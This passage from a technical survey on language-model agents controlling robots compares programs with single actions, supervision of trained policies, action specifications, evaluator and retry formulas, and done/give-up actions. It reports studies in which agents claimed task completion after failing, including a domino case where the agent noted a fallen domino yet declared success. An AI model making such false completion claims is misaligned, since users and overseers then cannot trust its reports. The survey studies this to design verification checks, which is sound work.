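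| Average | 64.0 → 75.0 | 70.1 → 72.8 | 29.6 → 25.1 |

Each average for the two large agents covers 900 episodes, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2 points. Claude Code's gain of 11.0 points is well beyond that, while Codex's gain of 2.7 points could be due to chance. Claude Code's median number of replies also fell from 30 to 12, and its average cost per episode fell from $1.40 to $0.77. Codex's median number of replies only fell from 25 to 23.

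In a sample of 180 episodes per agent, Claude Code's programs averaged 3.3 physical actions, 58% had a loop, and 54% observed the world after acting. Codex mostly still worked one action at a time, with the action wrapped in code. Its median program was a single line, and its programs averaged 0.9 physical actions because some only observed. Only 10% had a loop, and 8% observed after acting.

Programs helped Claude Code most with fixed steps, where it must make many small decisions if it takes one action at a time. They made no clear difference with poses and skills, which already produce a lot of movement per call. The benefits of skills and programs therefore partly overlap, and a designer who has one should expect less benefit from adding the other.

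Codex's one-line habit doesn't seem to be a fixed property of its model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, also running in Codex, to compare ordinary tool calls with Python programs that called the same robot functions. Programs raised success on 700 simulated task instances from 63.1% to 71.7%. The model solved 96 instances only with programs and 36 only with tool calls. On instances solved both ways, programs cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

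In one of these episodes, a single program replaced four tool calls. It calculated from the scene's geometry where to set down a bowl, lowered the bowl and released it. It would request an image only if the task was unfinished. In another episode, both versions of the agent dropped a moka pot. The version with programs fitted a plane to the pot's lid to work out how the pot was lying, then turned it upright and put it on the burner.

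Si and colleagues compared the two interfaces as wholes, so it's unclear which part produced the gain. Their program interface also kept variables from one program to the next and let the model choose which images to receive, while every tool call that moved the robot returned three images. The simulator also signalled to both versions when the task had succeeded. A real kitchen gives no such signal, so a program there needs its own check for when to stop.

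Programs are a riskier choice for small models. The fine-tuned model in the table did worse with programs on average and improved only at the joint level, where its episodes were longest. It was trained to imitate example episodes. Si and colleagues instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on 45 task instances, rewarding only task success. Its success rate on tasks and benchmarks outside the training set rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. The robot functions and tasks differ too much to compare these results with the table, but a small model can evidently learn to write useful programs.

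### Fewer decisions or more feedback

A program reduces the number of decisions the model makes and can also react to events between those decisions. To separate the two effects, Bai and colleagues restricted Claude Code to programs that could act but not observe, so each was a blind sequence of actions. They tested this setup with relative movements, fixed steps and image points, running 90 episodes with each.

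| Form | Success | Median replies | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 57.8% | 29 | $1.58 |
| Action sequence | 65.6% | 16.5 | $0.86 |
| Program | 75.6% | 14 | $0.79 |

At face value, making fewer decisions adds about 8 points and feedback inside the program adds another 10. With 90 episodes per form, each difference has a standard error of around 7 points, so the size of each contribution is uncertain, but the total gain of almost 18 points is unlikely to be chance. The reply counts support this interpretation, since programs needed hardly fewer replies than blind sequences, and most of their extra success must therefore come from something other than making fewer decisions.

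The type of task matters too, although each type has only 18 episodes per form. In tasks that require copying something from a picture or video, success rose from 33.3% with single actions to 66.7% with blind sequences, and programs that observe as they run did no better than the sequences. In these tasks, the agent knows the whole plan in advance and mainly needs to carry it out. In tasks where the agent has to find something out, such as which shell hides a coin, success rose from 66.7% with single actions to 72.2% with sequences and 88.9% with programs.

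Tasks that depend on precise contact, such as seating a graphics card in its slot, did not improve with either form. More observations don't help if the camera can't resolve the error. When the robot folds a T-shirt, for instance, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in its head camera's image.

Agents that wrote programs were also more likely to claim they had completed the task when they had failed. Of their failed episodes, 86.4% ended in such a claim, compared with 71.1% for agents that used single actions. The number of false claims still fell, from 27 to 19, because agents that wrote programs failed less often.

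### One program or several

Even if every program observes as it runs, the model may need to see the outcome and write another program. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object from one arm to the other, with 100 trials per task and condition. In the single-turn conditions, the model wrote one program and had no chance to respond to what happened. In the multi-turn conditions, it received the program's printed output and error messages and could write another.

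Text feedback of this kind improved most models' performance. Successful agents had their programs print the estimated positions of objects and checked, for example, whether one cube was higher than another before deciding that the stack was finished.

Several turns could make up for a lower level of action. Gemini-3-Pro did better with only low-level functions, several turns and written descriptions of what had changed in the scene than with high-level functions and a single turn. A missing skill is therefore less of a problem if the model can try, look and try again, provided the extra time and cost are acceptable.

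Fu and colleagues found that adding raw camera images to the text feedback made results worse, while adding descriptions written by a separate vision-language model made them better. This finding may already be out of date, because they tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When Berman and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions for models controlling an arm directly, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Designers using current models should test images again before adding a second model to describe them.

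Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that worked over several turns and used written scene descriptions, a library of reusable functions and nine candidate programs per turn. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat programs written by human experts on four of the seven tasks. The human programs ran once and could not be revised during a trial, so the comparison is partly between several attempts and one.

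In another test, a simulated mobile robot had to pick up a radio from a table, but it often drove so close that the radio disappeared from view. A single model-written program succeeded in 24% of 25 trials and a human-written one in 36%. CaP-Agent0, which could use its extra turns to move the robot to a better viewpoint after losing sight of the radio, succeeded in 56%.

### Programs on a physical arm

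Programs lost their advantage in the 650 episodes that Bai and colleagues ran on a physical arm. Each physical result for a fixed form in the table comes from 150 episodes, while each simulated result for the same five tasks comes from only 30.

| Agent and form | Simulation | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single actions | 66.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Code, programs | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| Codex, single actions | 73.3% | 60.0% |
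| Codex, programs | 73.3% | 56.0% |

Single actions scored 6 and 4 points higher than programs on the physical arm, but the standard error of those differences is almost 6 points. The results therefore don't show that programs are worse on real hardware, only that Claude Code's large advantage in simulation didn't carry over.

The likely reason is that programs rely on assumptions about where objects will be, which can prove wrong when a grasp slips or a camera is inaccurate. In one task, the agent had to place dominoes so that they would topple in a chain. Using single relative movements, Claude Code built a working chain in 27 replies. On the same layout, it wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and declared success after five replies. When the chain was set off, one domino fell sideways and the rest stayed up.

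This kind of failure is easy to recognise in the trace, where the agent makes several placements without observing between them and then claims completion. It isn't inevitable. In another episode, a toy house built by one of Claude Code's programs collapsed, and the agent successfully rebuilt it with a program. Avoiding the failure depends on whether the code checks for what goes wrong on the particular robot, which an agent that has worked only in simulation may not know.

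### A language model supervising a trained policy

Code is good at loops and conditions, but delicate movements are hard to express in it. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, the CaP-X team proposes a hybrid in which code handles the task's logic and recovery while a VLA handles fine movements. The designer must then decide how closely the language model should monitor the VLA.

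Berman and colleagues tried very close supervision. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement of a simulated arm, and a language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 kitchen-style tasks, this worked far better than having the language model control the arm alone. But MolmoAct did substantially worse with any of the language models supervising it than it did unsupervised. Claude Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the VLA more often, including when the VLA's proposal would have worked.

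The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own, and ran 36 trials per model. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 now did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the trials. Older Claude models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often as on the familiar tasks, which suggests they deferred to it without judging whether it was right.

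A short calculation explains why supervision can hurt on one set of tasks and help on another. Let s be the VLA's success rate alone, a the chance that supervision spoils a run that would have succeeded, and r the chance that it rescues one that would have failed. The supervised success rate is s(1 − a) + (1 − s)r, which is higher than s only if

(1 − s) · r > s · a

When the VLA succeeds 90% of the time, a supervisor raises the success rate only if it is more than nine times as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil one that would have succeeded. If the VLA always fails, any rescue raises the success rate.

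Even a small error rate adds up when the supervisor reviews every movement. If each review has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that ruins the run, a run of 100 movements has a 39% chance of being ruined. A supervisor that steps in less often has fewer chances to introduce such an error.

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this looser arrangement with a two-armed robot. The language model gives the VLA a short command, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and the VLA runs for several seconds before the model looks again. They describe the command as choosing an option, so the designer has to supply its termination condition. They compared three termination conditions in simulation, with 1,000 trials for each entry in the table.

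| When the VLA hands back control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| When a detector reports success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| After a duration the model predicted | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The choice hardly matters for short tasks, which need only one command. On the other tasks, the success detector did best, but it had the advantage of reading from the simulator which objects were touching, which a physical robot couldn't do. Predicted durations did worst on long tasks, probably because the VLA takes a different amount of time on each attempt.

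The detector does not have to be perfect. When Hu and colleagues deliberately made it wrong 10% of the time, performance didn't suffer. At higher error rates, false reports of success hurt performance a lot because the model moved on to the next command too early. In the kitchen, the robot would leave the counter without the cup. Missed successes did less harm, but the simulated detector made each mistake independently, so it usually got it right at the next check. A real detector that can't see a white cup against a white plate may miss it every time, and the VLA then keeps working on a finished command.

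Hu and colleagues recommend a fixed interval of 4 to 8 seconds for designers without a detector. Shorter intervals generally improved success but required more model calls, and long intervals caused multi-step tasks to run out of time. The study used static scenes and assumed that delays didn't matter, so the recommendation doesn't cover a kitchen where people move things around.

Their overall comparison fits what happened with MolmoAct. On short tasks like those in the VLA's training, a basic version of the two-level system and the VLA alone both succeeded 69.6% of the time. On long tasks, the basic version succeeded 40.6% of the time and the VLA alone 25.3%. The best version, with a success detector, more reasoning, better scene descriptions and lessons from earlier episodes, reached 67.1%. When a physical robot had to sort fruit onto plates of matching colour, the VLA alone placed 3 of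 15 pieces correctly, the basic version 9 and the best version 12.

All this depends on a VLA that responds to different commands. When the researchers fine-tuned another VLA on a single instruction, the two-level system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A VLA that scores well on its usual instructions can therefore still work poorly with a language model, which will word its commands differently.

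### When the model is too slow

Some corrections are needed sooner than the model can reply. Berman and colleagues' legged robots need 83 commands per second, and a single reply without reasoning takes 2.5 to 5 seconds, so about 200 to 400 commands would be due before it arrived. With reasoning at a high setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically take 15 to 60 seconds per reply.

A standing humanoid would fall before the model replied if nothing else corrected its balance. With its weight balanced 0.7 m above its feet, a small tilt grows by a factor of cosh(t/τ) after t seconds, where τ = √(height/gravity), or about 0.27 seconds. A tilt of half a degree becomes 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds.

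The fast controller below the model can be code that the model wrote. Berman and colleagues had models write Python controllers for a four-legged robot. The controllers written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good controllers, although they were far behind the other three models when they had to set the motors directly.

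Faster replies would solve only part of the problem. In RobotWorld, a benchmark by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), the simulation pauses while the model generates a reply. Agents sent commands for a limited number of steps and then saw the result. Five current models together still solved only one of 11 locomotion tasks, in which Claude Opus 5.5 kept a four-legged robot upright after pushes. GPT-6 Astra's humanoid fell 3.58 simulated seconds into a table-tennis task despite the model's attempts to correct its movement. In a pendulum-balancing task, the same model ended only 2.45 cm from the target but recovered too late to hold the pendulum steady for the required second. RobotWorld can also run programs that read the robot's state at every control step, but the researchers disabled this feature for the evaluation, so how much it would have helped is unknown.

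Slower events can also leave a model too little time to respond. Some events in Bai and colleagues' simulated tasks last 16 to 20 seconds, long enough for only two replies. On their physical arm, a game of Simon Says was difficult because the target moved while the agent was generating a reply. Codex solved it on all five layouts with programs that found the target in the camera image and followed it without waiting for another reply. Programs had no overall advantage on the physical arm, but they were the right choice for this task.

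### Where control should return to the model

Each return to the model costs a reply, while each action that runs without it may build on a mistake nobody has noticed. Let T be the time a reply takes, p the chance that an action goes wrong in a way the program doesn't catch, and c the time lost on every later action that builds on the mistake. If the model looks after every n actions, a mistake affects about n/2 later ones on average, and the cost per action is roughly

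T/n + p · c · n/2

This is lowest when n = √(2T/(p · c)). With a reply time T of 8 seconds, a loss c of 10 seconds per affected action and an uncaught error in 1% of actions (p = 0.01), the model should look again after about 13 actions. If errors are ten times as common, it should look again after four.

The numbers are invented, but the formula correctly predicts the direction of several results above. Slipping grasps and inaccurate cameras raise p, so a program that works in simulation is too long for a physical arm. Checks inside the program lower p and allow it to run longer. If a mistake is hard to undo, c is large and the model should look more often. The formula doesn't apply when an error becomes irreversible before the model can reply. No value of n is small enough in that case, so the program or the controller should make the correction.

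A fixed n is still crude, because a program can often detect that something has gone wrong. It's better to return control to the model at that moment and keep the count, or a timer, as a backstop. *PreAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, does this with stored programs. Before each step, it checks whether the screen is as expected. If it is, the step runs without a model call; otherwise, the model takes over from the current screen.

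The same rule lets the kitchen robot's program run as long as its checks pass. The program may retry a failed grasp once or twice, since slips are common and another attempt takes little time. It returns control to the model when the retries run out, when the blue cup is no longer where it should be, or when something happens that it has no branch for, such as the user speaking. It should also return control before a step where a mistake would be serious. If the model looked at an image before the robot left the counter, it would see that the robot was holding the white cup, which `gripper_full()` can't detect.

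A timeout has to stop the robot as well as end the model's wait. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a timeout interrupts the program, and the agent receives a report of the interruption. In Si and colleagues' setup, the model received a timeout message after 300 seconds, but the program kept running and any new program queued behind it. The model may then plan its next move from an image taken while the robot is still carrying out the previous move.

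## Specifying what each action needs, what it returns and how a task ends

When a `pick` call times out, the cup may be on the counter, in the gripper or on the floor. The model can plan its next move only if the result of the call distinguishes these cases. For each action, the designer specifies the possible results, along with the arguments, the conditions for starting and the test for success.

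### A full specification of pick

| Part | `pick(object)` |
|---|---|
| Argument | The identifier of one object in the robot's record of the scene, such as `cup_2` |
| Preconditions | The gripper is empty, `cup_2` is within reach, and a camera has seen it in the last five seconds |
| Duration | Usually 6 to 10 seconds; after 20 seconds the arm stops and holds still |
| Postcondition | The gripper holds `cup_2`, and `cup_2` no longer touches the counter |
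| Return value | Success or failure, the error if there is one, what the gripper now holds, and a new image |

The numbers are only examples. If `pick` is an option in the formal sense, the preconditions define where it may start, and the time limit and postcondition define when it stops.

The argument is an object identifier because the word "cup" could mean either cup. If the blue cup is `cup_2` and the user answers "the blue one", the robot can call the action with `cup_2`. The postcondition names the object for the same reason, so it isn't met just because the gripper is holding something.

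The possible errors need the same care:

| Error | State of the kitchen afterwards | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown_object` | Nothing has moved | Look again and use a current identifier |
| `out_of_reach` | Nothing has moved | Drive closer |
| `blocked` | The arm has stopped partway | Back off and approach from another side |
| `grasp_failed` | The gripper is empty and the cup may have shifted | Locate the cup again, then retry |
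| `wrong_object` | The gripper holds something else | Put it back |
| `timeout` | Unknown | Look before doing anything else |

A bare "failed" could describe any of the six rows, but each calls for a different response. When the physical arm that Bai and colleagues used can't complete a motion, it stops at the last point it can reach and reports this, in an error similar to `blocked`. A written specification also lets anyone who later audits the trace check each call against it.

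### Listing valid actions or giving templates

The model also needs a description of the calls it can make. The software can list every currently valid action, such as `pick(cup_1)`, `pick(cup_2)` and `open(drawer_3)`, or give templates, such as `pick(object)`, for the model to fill in.

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 16 language models in text-based simulations, with 100 tasks per environment. The last column shows how the average score, out of 100, changed when templates replaced the list.

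| Environment | Valid actions at one time | Templates | Change with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3–10 | 2 | −1.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 30–40 | 11 | −33.4 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 400–600 | 26 | +8.1 |

Templates did much worse in ALFWorld and somewhat better in SciWorld, where 13 of the 16 models gained. (Two models have the same SciWorld scores as each other in both conditions, which may be a copying error. Leaving one out lowers the average gain to 7.3.) Xu and colleagues conclude that the better format changes somewhere between 35 and 500 actions. But the format hardly mattered in WebShop, which has the shortest lists, so list length can't be the only factor.

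To test the effect of length separately, they padded ALFWorld's lists with plausible but useless actions, up to 1,024 entries. Success fell steadily as the list grew, by 29 points for one model. But only some of the models that were already fairly good at filling in templates came to do better with them than with the list. Other capable models still did better with the list, even at full length. The added actions were probably easier to rule out than the entries in SciWorld's lists, most of which are real options.

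A list of valid actions also shows the agent which preconditions hold. For example, `pick(cup_2)` might appear only when the cup is within reach. This probably explains part of the large gap in ALFWorld, where agents with templates made more invalid calls and repeated themselves more. A simulator already has this information, but in a real kitchen the software has to estimate from camera images which actions are valid. If it overlooks the blue cup, the right action is missing from the list.

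A list of every possible action gets too long when actions take several arguments. With 40 objects and 30 places to put them, `place(object, location)` alone needs 1,200 entries, and no list can cover a pose command with continuous coordinates. Templates avoid this, but the model can fill in an object that isn't there or is in the wrong state. A designer can combine the two by keeping the templates and listing the current values for each argument, which takes 70 entries instead of 1,200. The model can still choose a bad combination, such as putting a cup in a closed drawer, so the software has to check each call.

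Training on tool use over many turns seems to help models use templates. LongCat and Kimi-K2, the two best models with templates in ALFWorld, scored 41% and 35%, and their developers had trained them heavily on such tool use. This is only a correlation, but a tool call is itself a template with arguments to fill in. Models with more of this training than the 2025 models may do much better than the table suggests.

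### Thea's tools and evaluator

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents Thea, software that connects a language model to a robot's abilities. Each ability is a tool with a name, a description and typed arguments. On one two-armed robot, the tools include driving to a place, picking up and placing objects, opening drawers, tilting the head camera and reaching the user. Before every decision, Thea gives the model a summary of the scene with identifiers such as `cup_2`, which makes it close to the combination of templates and listed values.

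Each tool's description gives its preconditions, such as "target within reach, gripper empty", and what to try if the tool fails. The tool's file also contains a postcondition, which Thea never shows to the model. After every manipulation, the software automatically calls an evaluator, a separate vision-language model that receives only the postcondition and the current camera images, not the acting model's reasoning or its account of what happened.

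The evaluator returns success or failure with a reason. After one failed grasp, it reported that the bottle was still on the table, that the gripper had closed without lifting it, and that the robot had stopped too far away. The acting model then chooses how to respond. Thea records a change to the scene, such as "the robot now holds the cup", only after the evaluator has confirmed it.

A trained movement policy, such as a VLA, needs the evaluator for another reason: it outputs movements but no signal that it has finished. The evaluator therefore checks the action at regular intervals and can also report that it is still in progress. If the evaluator never reports success or failure, the run ends at a step limit.

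The model can ignore preconditions that are only written in an action's description. Thea enforces some rules in code instead. For example, before the robot's base moves, the software measures the distance to nearby obstacles and shortens or blocks the move if necessary. A designer can have the software check every precondition this way and refuse a call if any is unmet.

In the kitchen, refusing `pick(cup_2)` while the gripper holds the white cup uses up one reply, whereas running it could drop the white cup. But a refusal can be wrong if the robot's record of the scene is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports a full gripper, the software will refuse every `pick`, and the trace will show the model repeating the same call. The refusal should therefore include the unmet condition and the sensor reading behind it, so that the model can check the reading.

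### How much checking and retrying can help

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the benefit of an evaluator. Suppose one attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the evaluator judges an attempt correctly with probability α, whether it succeeded or failed. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes:

| | Evaluator reports success | Evaluator reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt succeeded | pα: the robot correctly moves on | p(1 − α): the robot repeats a finished step |
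| The attempt failed | (1 − p)(1 − α): the robot moves on by mistake | (1 − p)α: the robot tries again |

The robot makes another attempt whenever the evaluator reports failure, which has probability

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

To finish the step correctly on attempt j, the robot must first go through j − 1 attempts that lead to a repeat, and then have one that succeeds and passes. The probability of this is r^(j−1) · pα. Adding these up for at most k attempts gives

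p* = pα(1 + r + … + r^(k−1)) = pα · (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

A task of n equally difficult steps succeeds with probability (p*)^n.

If a task has ten steps that each succeed 85% of the time, the whole task succeeds without checks with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%. Now suppose an evaluator that is 90% accurate checks each step and allows up to five attempts. The probability that it rejects an attempt, r, is 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22, and the probability that an attempt succeeds and is accepted, pα, is 0.765. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.765 × (1 − 0.22^5) / 0.78, or about 0.980, and the whole task with probability 0.980^10, or about 82%.

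Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The task succeeds 50% of the time with up to two attempts per step and 74% with up to three, but allowing unlimited attempts instead of five adds less than half a percentage point. After five attempts, nearly all remaining failures are ones the evaluator didn't detect, so further improvement requires a more accurate evaluator. With up to five attempts, the task succeeds 91% of the time if the evaluator is 95% accurate and 98% if it is 99% accurate.

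Wang and colleagues tested their evaluator on 90 moments from robot runs, divided equally between success, failure and work in progress. It was right 93.3% of the time, and all six errors were false reports of success, two after failures and four while the robot was still working. The formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally common, but an evaluator that never rejects a real success and misses 6.7% of failures would raise the result of the ten-step example to 89%. Because the test included only 30 failures, the true rate of missed failures could plausibly be as high as 20%, which would lower the result to 71%. The rate at which the evaluator passes failed attempts is therefore a better measure to optimise than overall accuracy.

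Thea had the highest success rate on three physical tasks, and its lead grew with task length, as the formula predicts. Two of the rival systems used the same tools, but Thea also differs from them in how it plans and represents the scene, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from the evaluator.

### When retries fail or do damage

The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption cautious, because a model that knows why a grasp failed can move the robot and do better next time, as happened in one of their demonstrations.

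Results from other systems are less encouraging. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models control simulated robot arms directly on 22 long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success on individual subtasks rose from 34% on the first try to 50% after five or more. If each try had an independent 34% chance of success, five tries would have reached 87%. Part of the shortfall may come from agents that stopped because they wrongly believed they had succeeded. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, however, the software triggered corrections after a failed check, and only 2 of 32 recovered a failed grasp. Independent retries with a 50% chance of success would have recovered about 16.

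Repeated failures often share a cause, such as a cup that is too wide for the gripper. Suppose that 5% of steps are impossible for such a reason, while the overall first-attempt success rate is still 85%. Only a third of first-attempt failures then come from impossible steps, but the ten-step task succeeds about 52% of the time instead of 82%. It therefore makes sense to limit the robot to two or three attempts with the same method, after which it should change something, such as its position, the grasp or the tool.

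The formula also assumes that attempts do no damage, but a failed grasp can knock the cup to the floor. And if the evaluator fails to detect a cup already in the gripper, the robot may open the gripper to try again and drop it. If one in ten attempts that lead to a retry makes the step impossible, the ten-step task succeeds about 62% of the time.

The specification can remove some of this risk. A call to `pick(cup_2)` while the robot already holds `cup_2` can return success without moving the arm. Pouring is harder to handle, because a second pour adds more water to a full cup. For such actions, the software should measure the result again before allowing a repeat, and leave the decision to the model if the result is still unclear.

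### "Done" and "give up" as actions

The action an agent uses to end a task also needs a specification. In *CodeActionBench*, the agent calls `done` with a report and a claim about whether it succeeded. Evaluators can then count how often agents claim success after failing or report failure after succeeding. Across three configurations, the agents claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts. If the budget runs out before the agent calls `done`, there is no claim, and the record should distinguish this from a wrong claim.

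Thea ends a task when the model replies without calling a tool. That is simpler, but the model's claim to have finished is then free text, which software can't easily compare with the state of the kitchen. A VLA on its own makes no such claim, so *ReViP* (2026), a study of VLAs that stop or move on too early, has to infer that a task has ended when the robot's actions have almost stopped changing.

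An agent can reach its goal but fail to report the outcome correctly when it ends the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, without telling the agents whether their actions had worked, and scored the state of the world separately from the agent's final report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B.

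The models also failed to report correctly in different ways. InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without making a report, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make false ones. A model that runs out of steps may need a reminder when few remain, but the same reminder would only encourage a model that makes false reports to claim success sooner. Telling the agents whether each action had worked helped them reach the goal, but it improved reporting only in models whose reports already tended to match what they had achieved.

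`give_up` should be a separate action with a reason and a description of the state the robot leaves behind, such as "the blue cup is behind the toaster and I can't reach it". An agent also needs an incentive to use it. If success is worth 1 and everything else 0, a false claim costs nothing, so claiming success is never worse than giving up. Now suppose a false claim costs c, while giving up is still worth 0. An agent that believes it has succeeded with probability q should claim success only if q − (1 − q)c is positive, or

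q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, it should be more than 75% sure.

The same model can end failed tasks very differently in different setups. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and claimed completion in the other 24%. Bai and colleagues also gave it a way to give up, but in their tests it claimed completion in 70.9% of its failed episodes. The tasks and instructions differ, so the cause is unclear. A designer can't assume that a model will report failure as reliably on a new robot as it did on a benchmark.

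### False claims that the camera could have caught

Bai and colleagues studied these claims in the most detail:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised from the last images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
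| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

About a quarter of all claims were false, and failed episodes ended with a claim far more often than in any other way. A user who relied on the robot's claims would therefore rarely learn of a failure.

The failures were often visible in the last images the agent had received. The fresh judge had only those images, the instruction and a hint, but it recognised most of the false claims and confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. It was GPT-6 Astra, the same model that Codex was running. In one episode, Codex had to set up a chain of dominoes. It mentioned in its final report that one had fallen over, but still claimed completion. The judge saw it lying flat and concluded that the chain was broken.

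These rates come from 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six where a final image doesn't show the outcome well, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that it would be useful to let agents end an episode with a success claim only after the judge agreed. The share of false claims would fall from 26% to about 10% for Claude Code and from 22% to about 5% for Codex. The judge would wrongly reject about 3% of Claude Code's claims and 1% of Codex's.

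Checks on single actions achieved much less. Bai and colleagues added postcondition checks for grasping and placing, based on camera measurements and the state of the robot. The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. The researchers then ran 60 episodes with each of three variants:

| Variant | Successful episodes | Failed episodes | Failed episodes with a completion claim |
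|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| Report failed actions to the agent | 44 | 16 | 13 |
| Report them and retry automatically | 40 | 20 | 15 |

The share of failed episodes that ended in a claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, mainly because more episodes failed. The number of false claims hardly changed. With 60 episodes per variant, the drop in success could be chance, or some retries may have done damage. Either way, these results show no sign that the checks made the agents more successful.

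### What a check on the whole task must do

Every action in an episode can meet its postcondition while the task fails. If the user wanted a different cup but the robot picks up the white one, drives to the user and hands it over, a check on each call will pass. The checks will also pass if the dominoes all stand but one gap is too wide, or if the arm knocks over an earlier domino while placing the last one. Thea's evaluator doesn't cover these cases, because it judges one manipulation at a time and the acting model decides when the task is over.

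A task-level check has to start from the instruction, not the list of completed actions. If the user says "bring me my cup" and later answers a question with "the blue one", the check should test whether the blue cup is now with the user. This requires a new image, taken after the last movement and from an angle that shows the result. Some conditions apply to the whole episode. In one of the tasks by Bai and colleagues, the agent may lift only one of four shells to find a coin. A picture of the coin in the right place can't show how many shells the agent lifted, so the check needs the record of actions.

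The judge should work in a fresh context, without the agent's own account of what happened. Besides yes and no, it needs to be able to answer "can't tell", because the judge in that study rejected many completed tasks when the final image didn't show the outcome clearly. That answer would give the robot a reason to take another picture or measure something.

All this has to happen before the episode closes, while the robot still has enough budget to act on the answer. The software then treats `done` as a request and grants it only if the check passes. If the check fails, the agent receives the reason and can fix the problem or give up. For the kitchen robot, the check can establish that the user has the blue cup, but only the user's answer can establish whether that was the right cup.

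## Adding messages between agents

Suppose the user is in the next room and the kitchen robot is too wide for the doorway, so it has to hand the blue cup to a second robot. The second robot hasn't seen the counter or heard the user say which cup is theirs. The designer can add an action that sends a message from one robot to the other. Like a question to the user, this is a communicative action, but its recipient is another agent that acts at the same time and can make its own mistakes.

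### A decision process with several agents

The usual model for this situation is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, set it up for agents that can send messages. At each step, n agents choose actions a¹, …, aⁿ, and the next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ). The agents share a goal, but agent i chooses only from its own history of observations hⁱ:

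aⁱ = πⁱ(hⁱ)

An agent's actions include physical actions and sending messages. Sending a message takes time the agent could have spent moving, and the other agents receive it as part of their next observation.

A single agent can condense its history into one belief about the world. Two agents can't, because they have different histories and the best action for one depends on what the other will do. The second robot should drive to the doorway only if the kitchen robot is about to arrive with the cup. That depends on whether the grasp succeeded, which the second robot hasn't observed. It therefore has to estimate what the kitchen robot has observed as well as where the cup is.

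Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. In the worst case, known exact methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with problem size. A single planner that receives everyone's observations faces a PSPACE-complete problem, which is still hard but needs only polynomial memory. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) draws on later work by Goldman and Zilberstein to explain how communication can remove this difference by letting agents combine their partial observations into a joint view and plan as a single agent.

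This argument assumes that the agents share everything relevant they observe before the next choice, without errors or any penalty for communicating, and that they all then compute the same joint plan from it. A language model instead sends a sentence or two giving its interpretation of the situation. The result also concerns how hard it is to find the best plan, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will act better once it can send messages. Sending a message is another optional action, and the model may choose its messages badly.

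Some tasks require a message. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers two equally likely tasks that look the same to an agent but share no acceptable course of action. Without further information, the agent succeeds at most half the time. If the kitchen robot breaks down and the second robot has to fetch the cup itself, the second robot has this problem until somebody tells it "the blue one".

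### Cost, timing and format

If sending a message uses up a turn, a robot that announces "I'm taking the cup" can't start moving towards it until its next turn. A designer can avoid this delay by letting the model write a message and choose a physical action in the same reply. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps messages from using up a turn, by giving the agents time to write and read them before every action.

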